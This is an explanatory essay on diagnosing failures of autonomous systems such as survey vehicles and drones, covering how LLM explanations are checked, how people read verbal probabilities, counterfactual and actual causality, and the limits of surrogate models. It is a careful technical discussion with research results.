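4. The suggested check belongs to that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

If a reply breaks a rule or the server running the model fails, the operator gets a template sentence instead. In simulated server failures, the template always appeared within 10.3 seconds.

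Klymenko tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights on 260 simulated incidents, and ran one of them in two software frameworks, for a total of 1,300 explanations. The checks passed 1,296 of them. The four rejected replies all came from one model, which left out a closing bracket each time. The models' instructions included the rules, so the high pass rate is not surprising. The checks are more valuable as protection against a later change of model or instructions.

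The rules test an explanation's form much more than its meaning. Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations and judged 46 of them faithful to the evidence. The other four all came from one model with 7 billion weights, and some described growing noise as a steady bias. Two explanations said a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds, when 40 seconds was the time the detectors took to decide. The rules accepted both because the number 40 appeared in the input.

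An explanation can also be faithful but nearly uninformative. Eight of the ten rated texts from the smallest model only restated what the cause means. That model quoted a measurement from the evidence in 14 per cent of all its explanations, compared with 65 per cent for the largest model. The largest model took about 15 seconds per explanation and the smallest a quarter of a second, but the delay would hardly matter to an operator whose vehicle is waiting on the surface.

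The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents gave the wrong cause. The second rule guarantees this, because it would reject any text that corrected the mistake. An operator who relied on the system would read a wrong cause in one incident out of ten, written as confidently as the correct ones and sometimes with real measurements quoted in support. The detectors also output a single cause without a probability, so the text cannot show which decisions were close.

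The language models identified causes less accurately than the detectors. When Klymenko gave the four models the same evidence without the detectors' decision, they named the true cause in 47 to 59 per cent of incidents, compared with 90 per cent for the detectors. When given only the raw readings, they named it in 5 to 41 per cent, and two of them answered "instrument fault" almost every time. The best model named the true cause in 9 of the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, but it also disagreed with them in 89 of the 234 they got right. Letting it overrule them would have cut the number of correct decisions from 234 to 154.

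These results support leaving the decision to the detectors for this task and these models, but they are weaker evidence about language models in general. The incidents were synthetic, and Klymenko built both the benchmark and the detectors. The evidence lines only summarise what the detectors use, whereas real incidents come with maintenance records that a language model might also use. All four models tested were small by current standards. Klymenko was the only person to rate the explanations, and no operator judged whether they were useful.

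A survey team could adapt these checks to catch omitted causes. The software could pass the language model all four probabilities, and a seventh rule could reject any explanation that left out a cause worth checking. An explanation that mentioned only the strong current would then fail, and the operator would instead get a template naming both causes.

### How people read "likely"

A word such as "probably" conveys a probability only if the writer and the reader attach similar numbers to it. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. The table shows some of the results, which Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from 5,174 responses. The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the answers.

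| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80 per cent of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

The spread in interpretations is large enough to change a decision. Suppose an operator reads "The vehicle probably surfaced because of a strong current", takes "probably" to mean 85 per cent, and divides the rest equally among the other three causes. The thruster fault then gets 5 per cent, the probability at which recovery only breaks even. A colleague who takes "probably" to mean 60 per cent gives the thruster fault 13 per cent and recovers the vehicle. "Realistic possibility" is even worse, because according to Kucharski it officially means 40 to 50 per cent in the United Kingdom, but the median answer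 in the quiz was 60 per cent.

The people who took the quiz were mostly British or American and well educated, so the general public's interpretations may vary more. Professionals' interpretations vary too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less. For one of them, "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche.

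One reason for such low figures may be that "likely" has two meanings. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) argue that "likely" means a high probability when there are two possible outcomes, but often only "more likely than the others" when there are several. In one experiment, participants saw how many questions in an exam's question bank were about each of eight countries. A question about the United Kingdom had a 25 per cent chance of coming up, the highest of the eight, and 89 per cent of participants called it "likely". In other experiments, participants chose "likely" ranges of outcomes that covered less than half of the possibilities, then put the probability of those ranges at 60 to 70 per cent.

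A list of four causes can lead to the same mistake. An engineer may write "likely" for the leading cause at a probability of 0.35, and an operator may read it as 70 per cent. "The most likely of the four listed causes" is clumsier, but it conveys only the cause's rank.

People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, according to earlier experiments summarised in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). "A flooded battery housing is possible" may therefore sound more probable than "a loose cable is possible", even if the software uses "possible" for the same probability in both cases.

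Official scales assign probability ranges to words such as "likely", but the ranges differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 per cent for the United Nations' climate panel and 60 to 90 per cent for NATO. Teigen and colleagues give 55 to 80 per cent for US intelligence. The strong current's probability of 0.64 is therefore "likely" on the NATO and US intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's. If an unlisted cause has a 30 per cent chance, the strong current's probability falls to 0.45, which is not "likely" on any of these scales.

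### Language models and the same words

The same matching problem arises when a language model turns a given probability into a phrase. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on sets of 100 simulated estimates from an imaginary prediction program. For each set, the model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A calibration score of up to 1 measured whether higher numbers got stronger phrases and whether the model used the whole range.

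GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases lay on average 8 percentage points from the midpoints of expert scales. The two Qwen3 models scored 0.70 and 0.78, and the other six did worse. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, because they all used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Under a different measure of spread, four of them passed 0.40, but the best reached only 0.57. Giving the models the exact values instead of the 100 estimates didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words. A table of seven phrases in ordinary software would get the order right every time. It therefore makes sense to choose the phrase from such a table first and let the language model write the rest of the sentence.

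Language models also assign different probabilities to these words than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If an engineer writes "possible thruster fault" in a dive report, a language model summarising the report may treat the fault as more probable than the engineer meant.

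When a language model makes the diagnosis itself, as in the simulated trials by Halba and colleagues, its "probably" refers to its own uncertainty rather than a classifier's probability. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measured whether such words match how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. On the paper's scale, 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and at most 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. Further training on suitably worded answers raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. Even a perfect score would not make the words reliable, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

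Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the words two models used to express confidence with whether their answers were correct. They compiled the average human reading of 115 expressions and used it to convert the models' words into numbers. These numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. They propose learning a separate table of meanings for each model from its record of right and wrong answers. Such a table could help software interpret a model's diagnosis, but an operator will still read "likely" as people usually do.

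### Numbers beside the words

Printing the number next to the word is the simplest way to narrow the range of readings. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities* with 924 people, who read eight statements from US intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. One group saw only words such as "very unlikely". A second could click to see a table of official meanings, a third could see the meaning by hovering over the phrase, and a fourth saw it in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

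The experiment measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32 per cent with words alone, 39 per cent with the table, 40 per cent with the mouse-over text and 66 per cent with brackets. Fewer than half of the people offered the table or the mouse-over text reported or showed any use of it. Part of the brackets' advantage is that people who see a range can copy it, and the experiment didn't test whether they made better decisions. But it does show that putting numbers in the sentence conveys the intended range better than putting a key in the manual or behind a click.

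People can also misunderstand numerical probabilities. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence percentages. Some took the figure as the probability that an answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so it did not need checking again. Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

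Eight interviews with people aged 16 to 29 can't show how common each reading is, and ship's engineers may be more used to probabilities. But an operator could make a similar mistake with "strong current, 64 per cent; thruster fault, 26 per cent" and think that the current did about two thirds of the damage and a weak thruster a quarter. The operator would then believe that the thruster is certainly faulty, if only slightly.

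The sentence can prevent this by stating what the number counts, and rounding the number reduces false precision. For the survey vehicle, it might read, "The cause is not established. Of 100 failures with readings like these, a strong current would cause about 65 and a thruster fault about 25. Check the thruster on deck before the next dive." This is three times as long as the original template, but an operator who knows the costs can use it to work out that recovering the vehicle is worthwhile.

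## Whether the named class caused the failure

Suppose the classifier assigns a well-calibrated probability of 0.95 to a thruster fault, and a technician then inspects the vehicle on deck and finds a weak thruster. The operator still does not know whether the weak thruster ended the survey. The current may have been strong enough to stop a healthy vehicle too, in which case replacing the thruster will not prevent the same failure on the next dive.

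The label "thruster fault" is evidence that a failure resembles earlier failures with the same label. To plan the next dive, the operator needs to know whether the vehicle would have finished the survey if its thruster had been healthy. The records contain only dives that took place, so answering this counterfactual question also requires further assumptions or a trial.

### Depth or a timer

More records may not help operators identify the cause of a failure. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a sensor that always stops working in the middle of a dive. Suppose the vehicle always descends at the same rate, reaches 3,000 metres after two hours, and loses the sensor at that point. Either a seal is leaking under the pressure and needs replacing, or a setting is switching the sensor off after two hours and needs correcting. Every log would fit both explanations, however many dives were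 recorded, because depth and time increase together on every dive. A classifier trained on these logs would learn whichever label the operators had given them.

Thierauf and Scheutz think the setting is the more reasonable guess, unless the sensor has flooded. To find out which guess is right, the team has to separate the effects of depth from those of time.

| Trial | If depth is the cause | If the timer is the cause |
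|---|---|---|
| Run the sensor on deck for three hours | It keeps working | It stops after two hours |
| Descend to 3,000 metres in one hour | It stops after one hour | It stops after two hours |

The deck trial is cheaper, and the team can run it between dives. If the sensor stops after two hours on deck, depth isn't needed to explain the failure, though the trial doesn't show that the seal is sound. A battery that runs flat after two hours would give the same result, so someone should still look at the settings.

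### Interventions and actual causes

Both trials are interventions. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) defines an intervention with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable from the values of others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and keeps all the other equations. On an ordinary dive, a depth of 3,000 metres implies that two hours have passed. A faster descent breaks that link, so the sensor will stop early only if its failure depends on depth.

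General causality concerns kinds of events, as in "weed causes loss of thrust", while actual causality concerns a single event, as in "weed made this vehicle surface". In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a particular failure, especially a rare one, calls for actual causality.

The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test used in law, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test works well for a vehicle that failed with a slightly weak thruster in a moderately strong current, but could have coped with either one alone. The vehicle would have finished if either had been absent, so each is a cause.

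The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else was about to produce the same outcome. Suppose the vehicle has lost its position fix, and its decision logic will order it to surface after half an hour without one. After twenty minutes the thruster fails, and the vehicle surfaces. It would have surfaced ten minutes later even with a healthy thruster, so the test does not count the thruster fault as a cause, although the fault plainly ended the dive.

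Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the same problem using two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Halpern holds some other facts as they actually were and then applies the but-for test. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, the thruster fault is a cause if we hold fixed the fact that the order to surface never came.

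The drawback is that the test compares the real run with an odd imagined one, in which the vehicle carries on for hours without a position fix and never receives the order. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) raises this difficulty for robots. Such a test may force combinations that the robot's controller would never produce, and its result is weaker the further the imagined run departs from the real one.

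Suppose that the current and the thruster fault were both present throughout, and that either alone would have stopped the vehicle. Under Halpern's definition, the two together are a cause and each is only part of it, whereas under the earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl, each is a cause by itself. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right and judges them by their usefulness. Whichever definition the operator uses, repairing the thruster alone will not get the vehicle moving again.

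Halpern and Pearl also stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a chosen model. If a model of a forest fire has a variable for the match but none for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause in it. Likewise, a team whose model of the vehicle treats the mission plan as fixed will never find that the plan was at fault. This problem resembles that of the unlisted cause, and using a simulator does not remove it.

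### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a simulated car. A neural network steers the car along a track with numbered obstacles, and the car hits one. The researchers can remove any of the obstacles and rerun the scene. They count the outcome as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle again.

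- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

A set is "minimal" if no smaller part of it would do. Other minimal sets may exist, so a crash can have several explanations of either kind. In the paper's main example, the car crashes into obstacle 6.

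| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, but if someone who read it cleared obstacle 3, the car would crash exactly as before, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation, although they do not cause the crash on their own. Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient sets, but removing it might not help, since there may be other sufficient sets without it. Removing obstacle 6 would prevent a collision with obstacle 6, but that is uninformative.

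The two kinds of explanation suit different people. An engineer who wants more examples of a rare crash can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place, move everything else, and run the car again. Someone who wants to prevent the crash needs to know that obstacles 1 and 3 must both change.

The same holds for the survey vehicle. If a weak thruster and a strong current were each enough to stop it, either is a sufficient explanation, and the only necessary explanation is the pair. If it took both to stop the vehicle, the pair is the sufficient explanation, and each is a necessary explanation on its own. The label "thruster fault" could be correct in both cases, but repairing the thruster would have prevented the failure only in the second.

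Removing the cause named in a necessary explanation changes the outcome, but the run may still fail. By the definition, the outcome also changes if the car misses obstacle 6 and hits another one. Elimelech and colleagues show a scene where the car still crashes, but somewhere else, after they remove one obstacle. An operator who wants a successful run has to check that the run succeeds, not only that the original failure is gone.

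### How many runs it takes

With n obstacles there are 2ⁿ sets to try, so the number of simulations can double with each added obstacle. Both teams shorten the search by first trying the obstacles with the highest estimated degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle. In the example, obstacle 3 has a responsibility of 1/2, because removing it changes the outcome only if one other obstacle is removed too. The software estimates these values from a sample of random removals.

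Elimelech and colleagues tested the search for sufficient explanations on 32 crashes, eight at each of four obstacle counts. They left out obstacles that the car had not seen before it crashed, because these could not have affected its steering. The table gives the median number of simulation runs. The guided search includes 200 runs for estimating responsibility and a final step that removes unnecessary obstacles.

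| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

In small scenes the estimates take more work than they save, but in scenes with 15 obstacles the guided search needed about a third as many runs. It always found an explanation of the smallest possible size, usually two or three obstacles. Without the final step, it stopped after about 207 runs but named seven or eight obstacles in the larger scenes, which is far less useful to a reader.

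Yaacov and colleagues tested the search for necessary explanations on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had seen. They did not let the software remove the obstacle that the car hit. The guided search needed about 5 to 78 per cent fewer runs than the exhaustive one across all track types and numbers of obstacles, but it still took 2,305 runs in the hardest setting.

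They also used the explanations to look for a similar scene in which the car avoided the failure, with a limit of 400 runs. In the simpler simulator, their method and random changes to the scene both always succeeded, but their method changed the scene less. On one type of track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 for their method, 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs, and 1.03 for random changes. In the more realistic simulator, their method succeeded most often, though not always.

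Both teams ran the scene again with some obstacles removed and observed where the car went, without looking inside the neural network. Causal claims about a system's surroundings therefore require a simulator, or trials that people can repeat with something changed, but not access to the system's internals.

The claim is about the surroundings and takes the controller as given. It does not explain why the network's decision logic failed to steer past obstacles that a better driver might have avoided. The method also treats the shape of the track as fixed, so "the bend was too tight" can never be an explanation. It assumes that the same scene always produces the same run, and that one obstacle can be removed without moving the others. This last assumption could fail at sea, where a change in the current may also bring in the weed that jams the propeller.

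### The nearest settings that would have worked

*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) addresses inputs that vary by degree, such as a current or a loss of thrust, unlike an obstacle, which is either on the track or not. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, developed an older method for robots that stack cubes and drop balls into containers. It divides each quantity into intervals and looks for the smallest change that would probably have led to success. This produces contrastive explanations, which compare what happened with something that would have worked.

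For the cubes, the method has four steps:

1. Choose the variables. These were the upper cube's offset in two directions, the height of the drop, the colours of both cubes, and whether the upper cube stayed on top.
2. Simulate 20,000 attempts with random values for the possible causes.
3. Learn a causal Bayesian network from the results. This is a diagram of which variables affect which, with a table of probabilities. The software found that the offsets and the height affected success but the colours did not.
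4. After a failure, change the settings step by step, starting with the smallest changes, until the network predicts success with a probability above 0.8.

In one example, the robot dropped a cube from 5 centimetres, 1.5 centimetres off centre. The network predicted a 58 per cent chance of success. Lowering the drop height by one interval raised the chance to 91 per cent, so the explanation was "The upper cube was stacked too high." Moving the cube one interval closer to the centre would also have been enough. The explanation named the height only because of the order in which the software tried the variables.

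Another weakness of the example is that the explanation identifies a change that improves the odds without showing that this particular cube would have stayed on. The attempt already had a 58 per cent chance of success, and a lower drop would still have failed about one time in ten.

The method needs far less labelling than a cause classifier. A person or the simulator only has to record whether each attempt succeeded, while Das and colleagues had to attach a cause to every failure in their simulated kitchen. But the method depends on strong assumptions. The experimenters must include the right variables and be able to set the possible causes at random. Setting them at random removes the risk that a hidden factor drives both the supposed cause and the outcome. The learned diagram must also be correct. In the ball experiment, the software could not determine the direction of four links, and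 the researchers set them by hand.

To test the simulator, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro ran 180 real stacking attempts on each of two robots. The match between predicted and measured chances of success scored 71 per cent for one robot, 69 per cent for the other, and 72 per cent for balls. These scores show how close the probabilities were, not how many explanations were right. The two robots' results matched each other more closely, at 85 per cent, which suggests that much of the mismatch came from the simulator. For example, it overestimated the chance of success for high drops.

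A follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), used such networks to correct the position of a cube before the robot let go. In simulation, this cut failures from 74 to 1.9 per cent for a single cube, and from 81 to 20 per cent for towers of three cubes stacked on a base. A simpler network that modelled one cube at a time did slightly better on the towers, at 18 per cent, with a twentieth of the data. But only the larger network could trace a tower's fall at the third cube to a first cube that was off centre. A classifier that used only the last few seconds of telemetry would miss this kind of delayed cause.

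Preventing failures is weaker evidence about their causes than it appears. The larger network also predicted failure for about 90 per cent of the towers that would have stood. These false alarms did little harm because moving a cube towards the centre is harmless, and the success rate still rose. A survey team that replaced a thruster after every warning could also see fewer failures despite many false alarms, but at much greater expense.

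### Editing a software agent's run

Software agents are easier to test, because a program can save the state of a run and restart it from there. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check suspected causes. A language model reads the log of a failed run, divides it into separate attempts at the task, and proposes an error in each. DoVer then edits the suspect message or plan, keeps everything before it, and reruns the agents from that point three times.

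The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the edited instruction in at least two runs but make little or no further progress. Many cases are inconclusive, typically because the agents did not follow the instruction. The results below are for GPT-4o on three sets of tasks that require searching for information.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
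|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the language model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and the agent did so, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the first run. The diagnosis was plausible, and only the rerun showed that it was wrong.

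A refuted suspicion can still concern a real error. If a run contains two errors and either is enough to make it fail, correcting only one won't prevent the failure, as with obstacle 3. Several different edits can also repair the same run, so a successful edit shows that the failure was avoidable at that step, but not that the step was the only cause.

A rerun may also succeed by chance, since a language model may answer differently each time. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If every rerun had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, a harmless step given five replacements would have a 67 per cent chance of looking responsible. DoVer's requirement of two successes in three would reduce this to about 10 per cent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes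 shifts.

All these methods need more than a log. Ma, Zhang and colleagues could not use the published logs of Who&When, the benchmark for finding the failing step, because the logs contained only messages and no saved states, so they had to run the tasks again. They also reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered the marked step uncertain in 14, including seven where they found no clear error at that step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also asserts the need for a rerun in its title.

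A cause class can still be a good starting point for such a test. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, sort failures of automated workflows into 16 classes and link each class to one of seven repair strategies. For "poor prompt design", for instance, the repair is to make the prompt more specific. Their software applies the repair and reruns the workflow. It repaired 71.3 per cent of failures. A successful rerun is stronger evidence that the repair works than that the label is correct, because several classes share a strategy and a wrong label can therefore lead to the right repair.

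### When nobody can replay the failure

The team cannot repeat the dive under the same conditions. By the time the survey vehicle is on deck, the current has changed and the weed may have fallen off the propeller. The team can simulate the dive without the fault, but a simulator with too little drag will show a healthy vehicle finishing a survey that it would really have abandoned. A sensible first check is to simulate the dive with the faults included. If the simulated vehicle does not surface early, as the real one did, the team has little reason to trust the simulator's prediction for a healthy vehicle.

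The team will also be unsure of the exact conditions. Halpern and Pearl point out that probabilities can be attached to the possible background conditions, so the answer becomes a probability instead of a yes or no. The team might simulate a healthy thruster in 100 different currents that fit the telemetry. If the vehicle finished the survey in 30 of them, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that a healthy thruster would have saved it. The class probability could still be 0.95, because that is the probability that the thruster was faulty, not that the fault changed the outcome.

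Real trials avoid simulator error, but they are slow. Yaacov and colleagues could usually complete 400 simulated drives in under half an hour. Sentry's dives typically last 12 to 24 hours, so 400 of them would take at least 200 days. A team at sea has time for perhaps one or two trials, and can use the class probabilities to help choose them. The team could measure the missing thrust by running the thruster against a known load on deck, then use that figure in the simulator instead of a guess.

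If no trial is possible, the report should make clear to the operator what has not been tested. An accurate report would be: "The readings resemble earlier thruster faults. We have not tested whether the vehicle would have finished with a healthy thruster."

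## Explaining a system without seeing its decision logic

Suppose trials have shown that the survey vehicle surfaced early because of a thruster fault, and that it would have finished with a healthy thruster. The operator may still wonder why it surfaced instead of carrying on. The answer depends on the vehicle's decision logic, which the manufacturer may keep secret or which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

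When engineers cannot see a vehicle's decision logic, they often train a surrogate model, a second and usually simpler model that learns to reproduce the vehicle's behaviour. They record many situations and what the vehicle did in each, fit the surrogate to these records, and use the surrogate's logic to explain the vehicle's decisions. The surrogate's fit is how often it reproduces the vehicle's actions. Even with an almost perfect fit, its explanations can be unfaithful, meaning they do not name what actually produced the vehicle's decisions.

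### Four rules for one drone

The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained from the outside receives only situations and actions.
2. Several decision rules would have produced the same actions in those situations.
3. These rules imply different reasons for the same action.
4. The record alone therefore cannot show which reason is the true one.

A hypothetical drone inspects a pipeline. It flies out slowly, using 20 per cent of its battery per kilometre, and returns quickly, using 10 per cent per kilometre. On each of 200 flights, it took off fully charged and turned back 3 kilometres out, with 40 per cent of its battery left. Its rule may be to turn back when the battery falls to 40 per cent, when it reaches 3 kilometres, when either condition is met, or only when both are.

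All four rules fit all 200 flights. A surrogate trained on the logs might use only battery level, and the operator would then read "The drone turned back because its battery was low." That surrogate would fit every flight, but so would one that used only distance. Preferring the simplest rule doesn't help choose between them, since a battery limit is as simple as a distance limit.

The same difficulty arises when researchers infer a system's goals from its behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several goals typically fit the behaviour, even with unlimited data.

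The second premise is the most open to challenge because it depends on what the record contains. If the drone had sometimes taken off half charged, the logs might have ruled out some of the rules. The conclusion also applies only to evidence from the record. A manual that mentions a battery limit would be good evidence for the battery rule, but the surrogate would not have learned of that limit from the flights.

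### Identical behaviour with different internals

Trained systems show this pattern. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks all learned from the same examples and differed only in their random starting weights. Verification software then calculated every state each taxi could reach and how likely it was to get there. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the jobs.

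For each network, they next ranked the ten input features, such as fuel and position, by how strongly small changes in each affected the output. Only 21 of the 82 networks shared a ranking with another network, and those 21 had nine different rankings. Some of the differences were small. For example, the same feature came first in all nine, and fuel was always second or third. But the researchers found important differences between networks when they gave five of them more jobs than in training. The table shows each network's probability of completing all the jobs.

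| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

An observer who watched only five-job runs could not have told these networks apart. Gross and colleagues did not test whether the different rankings account for the different results, so the rankings may not be good explanations.

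Outside models of real traffic also disagree about which features matter. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained models to predict a car's actions, such as steering left at low speed, from the positions and movements of nearby objects. They kept 100 tree-based models and 32 neural networks that performed about equally well, and compared how these ranked the importance of more than 40 features. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the tree-based models averaged 0.32 and the neural networks 0.07. The models agreed more on which few features mattered most. An explanation that names only the top feature is therefore safer than one that lists ten, though it can still be wrong when the models agree on it.

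Choosing the surrogate with the best fit may even make matters worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person, using camera images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can reproduce the recorded braking almost perfectly by relying on the light, but on the road it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until something else applies the brakes. The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove.

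### Telling the rules apart

One objection to the argument is that engineers don't have to rely on old records. They can arrange flights that separate battery from distance, as the trials of the failing sensor separated depth from time. For the pipeline drone, two such flights would separate all four rules. In one, the drone takes off with 80 per cent charge. In the other, it carries a battery with twice the capacity, so that each kilometre out uses only 10 per cent. (The table ignores the extra weight.)

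| Rule for turning back | Ordinary flight | Start at 80 per cent | Double battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 40 per cent | 3 km | 2 km | 6 km |
| Distance of 3 km | 3 km | 3 km | 3 km |
| Either condition | 3 km | 2 km | 3 km |
| Both conditions | 3 km | 3 km | 6 km |

The flight at 80 per cent needs a pilot standing by, because a drone following the distance rule would turn back with 20 per cent of its battery left and need 30 per cent to get home. Once the drone has passed 2 kilometres, the pilot knows which rule it follows and can call it back.

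The objection is correct, and researchers have run such tests on trained systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. Its behaviour in training fitted both "reach the coin" and "go right". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In the dashboard example, de Haan and colleagues note that someone could switch the light on and off and watch whether the human driver brakes.

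Engineers who can run a copy of the control software on a bench may not need to fly the drone at all. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from a single decision by a game-playing agent and repeatedly queries the agent with altered situations. The search finds the connected group of situations in which the agent would act the same way, and the smallest changes that would alter its action. A similar search might show that the drone would have flown on with 41 per cent of its battery left, but would still have turned back at 2.9 kilometres. The answers come from the real decision logic, so they do not depend on the accuracy of a surrogate. The engineers need permission to run the software but do not have to understand its internals.

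An experiment can only distinguish between rules that predict different results. A drone that turned back after a fixed flying time would match the distance rule on both test flights if it always flew at the same speed. The engineers would need a third flight, at a different speed, to tell the two rules apart. A test can also show that every rule on the list is wrong. If the drone that took off with 80 per cent charge turned back at 2.3 kilometres, none of the four rules would fit. That distance would suggest a rule that compares the remaining charge with the charge needed to get home.

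So the objection limits the argument but does not refute it. Operators can learn about a system's decision logic by observing its behavior, but the evidence has to come from situations chosen so that different possible reasons for a decision would produce different behavior. Routine flights may not include such a situation, even over months.

### When a prediction is enough

A different objection is that the operator may not need the true reason. If the surrogate correctly predicts that the drone will turn back 3 kilometres out, the operator can put a second crew there, whichever rule the drone follows.

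Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, defend a careful version of this position. They borrow from constructive empiricism, which holds that a good theory must agree with everything observed but need not be true of what nobody can observe. On their account, a surrogate must match the system in every recorded case, and engineers must revise it as soon as a new case contradicts it. They do not claim that the surrogate contains the system's true reasoning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly points out that identifying a single goal is often unnecessary, because all the plausible goals may lead to the same result in a given application.

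Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, concede this for prediction but not for claims about how something works. They write about scientific models, but the distinction also applies to autonomous systems. An operator can use either surrogate to predict where the drone will turn on the next ordinary flight, but after buying the double battery to inspect more pipeline, the operator will get 6 kilometres from one surrogate and 3 from the other.

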